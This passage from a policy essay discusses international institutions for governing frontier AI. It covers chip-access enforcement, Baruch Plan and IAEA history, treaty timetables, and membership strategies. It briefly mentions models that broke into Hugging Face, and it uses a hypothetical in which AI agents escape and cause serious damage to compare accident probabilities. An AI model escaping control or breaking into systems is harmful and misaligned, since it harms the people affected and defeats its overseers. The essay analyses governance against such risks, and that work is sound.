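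The same rule would have to bind Chinese companies. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within two days. The Chinese government therefore gets some evidence early, but has no duty to share it.

### Proposals for new institutions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four possible bodies. A commission would build scientific agreement on risks and benefits, which is roughly what the UN panel now does. A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They expected this organisation to have trouble keeping its standards up to date and persuading states to join. A public-private partnership would widen access to advanced AI, and a joint research project would work on safety.

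*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions and would use access to chips to persuade states to join. National regulators would check large training runs, and an International AI Agency would align their rules and monitor companies and data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Stockpiled chips would not help a country for long, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. The fourth institution, a partnership between the United States and its allies, would eventually carry out the largest training runs.

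Governments have since made a looser proposal. On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and nearly all the leading AI companies are based in these countries. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a separate global agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

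| Proposal | Members | Powers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | Governments, perhaps with companies and civil society | Sets standards, helps to apply them, may monitor | Possibly control of inputs such as chips |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Probably US allies, without China | Sets standards, monitors companies and data centres | No large chip purchases for countries that fail |
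| The 21-country statement | UN members | Sets standards, verifies compliance, convenes states at agreed thresholds | No penalty named |

Belfield has the clearest answer on enforcement. The approach would work best against chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, though Belfield acknowledges that they might resent it. It would work worst against the United States, since American companies design most of the chips, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were American. China would have little reason to accept standards its rivals had written. Belfield replies that existing export controls only cut China off from chips, whereas the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

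Other writers have called for international action. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, compares four designs and prefers an organisation of governments in which experts and civil society take part. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. Koh and Walton call for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026).

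### The Baruch Plan and the long road to 1970

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented the plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. American officials and scientists had worked out most of this that spring. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment and that no great power should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the controls were working.

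Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto. On 1 July, with the talks barely under way, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan still had to pass the Security Council. The talks continued without agreement until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

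*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Those on the Baruch Plan attribute its failure to the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The suspicion was understandable, since the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. But Gromyko's counterproposal asked the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Even a fairer plan might have failed, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945.

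The next attempt was much less ambitious. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to help countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and both superpowers joined the resulting agency, the IAEA, when it began work in 1957. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, nearly 24 years after Baruch's speech. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The IAEA's model agreement for wider inspections followed in the early 1970s.

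### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is useful almost everywhere, that private companies control it, and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. They also note that governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas nobody doubted the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it lets researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from plans that failed, and discuss ambitious ideas more easily.

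This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that governments should copy the IAEA. Most analyses in the review stress the limits of the IAEA model. Belfield makes the stronger claim that parts of it would transfer to AI, because training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres. Each nuclear item under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better methods reduced the need for computing. It is already weak for cyberattacks, which take little computing.

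The warnings from nuclear history apply to AI more easily. One study in the review concludes that a plan that locks in one country's lead can't look fair to its rivals. That is a problem for both Belfield's chip agreement and Anthropic's hope of negotiating from far ahead. Another study uses the example of Soviet spies, who got into the wartime bomb project despite extreme secrecy, to argue that rivals would also stay close behind a secret AI project, leaving its builders little time to make their system safe.

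### What the nuclear timetable would mean for AI

Open-weight models recently needed about six or seven months to match the cyber abilities of the best closed ones. The IAEA opened eleven years after Baruch's speech. At the recent pace, open-weight models would catch up with a new leader about twenty times in that period. The pace may also increase. In July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". If they are right, an agency that also took eleven years and opened in 2037 would come far too late to shape the most important decisions.

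Governments can act faster when they are frightened and the commitment is modest. They adopted the nuclear accident convention five months after Chernobyl. The G20's leaders set up the Financial Stability Board less than five months after their first summit on the financial crisis, largely by strengthening an existing forum. A reporting format, a duty to preserve records and a list of emergency contacts are similarly modest, and governments could agree on them without deciding who should lead in AI.

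The rules must also be able to change quickly. A treaty that listed dangerous models by name in April 2026 would already be out of date. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed if members can't reach consensus. The change binds every member about six months later, without parliaments having to ratify it again. An AI agreement could let members update test methods, reporting deadlines and capability thresholds in the same way. The United States and China would probably refuse to be outvoted on thresholds that could delay their own companies, but they might accept majority votes on reporting forms.

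### A small group first, or everyone first

Governments could begin with a few countries that accept strict duties and then admit others, or with nearly all countries and light duties that grow stricter. In an invented example, twelve companies build frontier models, four of them in China. Without common rules, each has a 5% chance every year that one of its AI agents escapes and does serious damage, so the chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 46%.

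- If a small group without China halves the risk at its eight companies, the chance falls to about 33%.
- If light duties cut the risk by a fifth at all twelve companies, it falls to about 39%.
- If all twelve companies accept the strict duties, it falls to about 26%.

The small group therefore does better at first, but strict duties for everyone would achieve more. Its early advantage is also fragile. If Chinese companies saw the group as a hostile bloc and hurried, raising their risk from 5% to 7%, the overall chance would go back up to 39%. The example treats accidents as independent, which is optimistic when companies use similar methods.

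The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is the best precedent for a small group that expands. The G7 countries started it in 1989 with a few partners, and it published its first recommendations the following year. China joined in 2007, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the rules, partly because the group publishes a list of countries with weak controls and banks are wary of doing business in those countries. However, many governments pass the required laws and then barely apply them.

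This order is failing if the countries whose participation matters most stay out and write their own rules. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has about 80 members, but Russia refused to join and started the process that led to the UN convention of 2024. An AI agency made up of American allies could meet the same response, since China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, in 2025.

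The IAEA is the precedent for starting with almost every country. It began with light duties that both superpowers could accept, and those duties became more demanding over decades. Belfield counts 178 members, compared with 193 in the United Nations. A sign that this approach is failing is that countries keep joining and meeting while their duties stay the same, as has happened with the eleven cyber norms since 2015.

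Governments could choose a different order for each function. Warnings and technical help should start with every country, because they require few secrets and an unprotected hospital anywhere can spread an infection. Monitoring could start with the few governments that oversee frontier companies, but only if China is included from the beginning. Otherwise, the first rules would reflect American law and China would have to sign them or stay out, much as the Soviet Union had to in 1946. The founders could also set a deadline. If no inspector had entered a data centre after two years, for example, members would have to vote on whether to continue. Warnings and technical help would remain available to every country whatever happened to the inspections.
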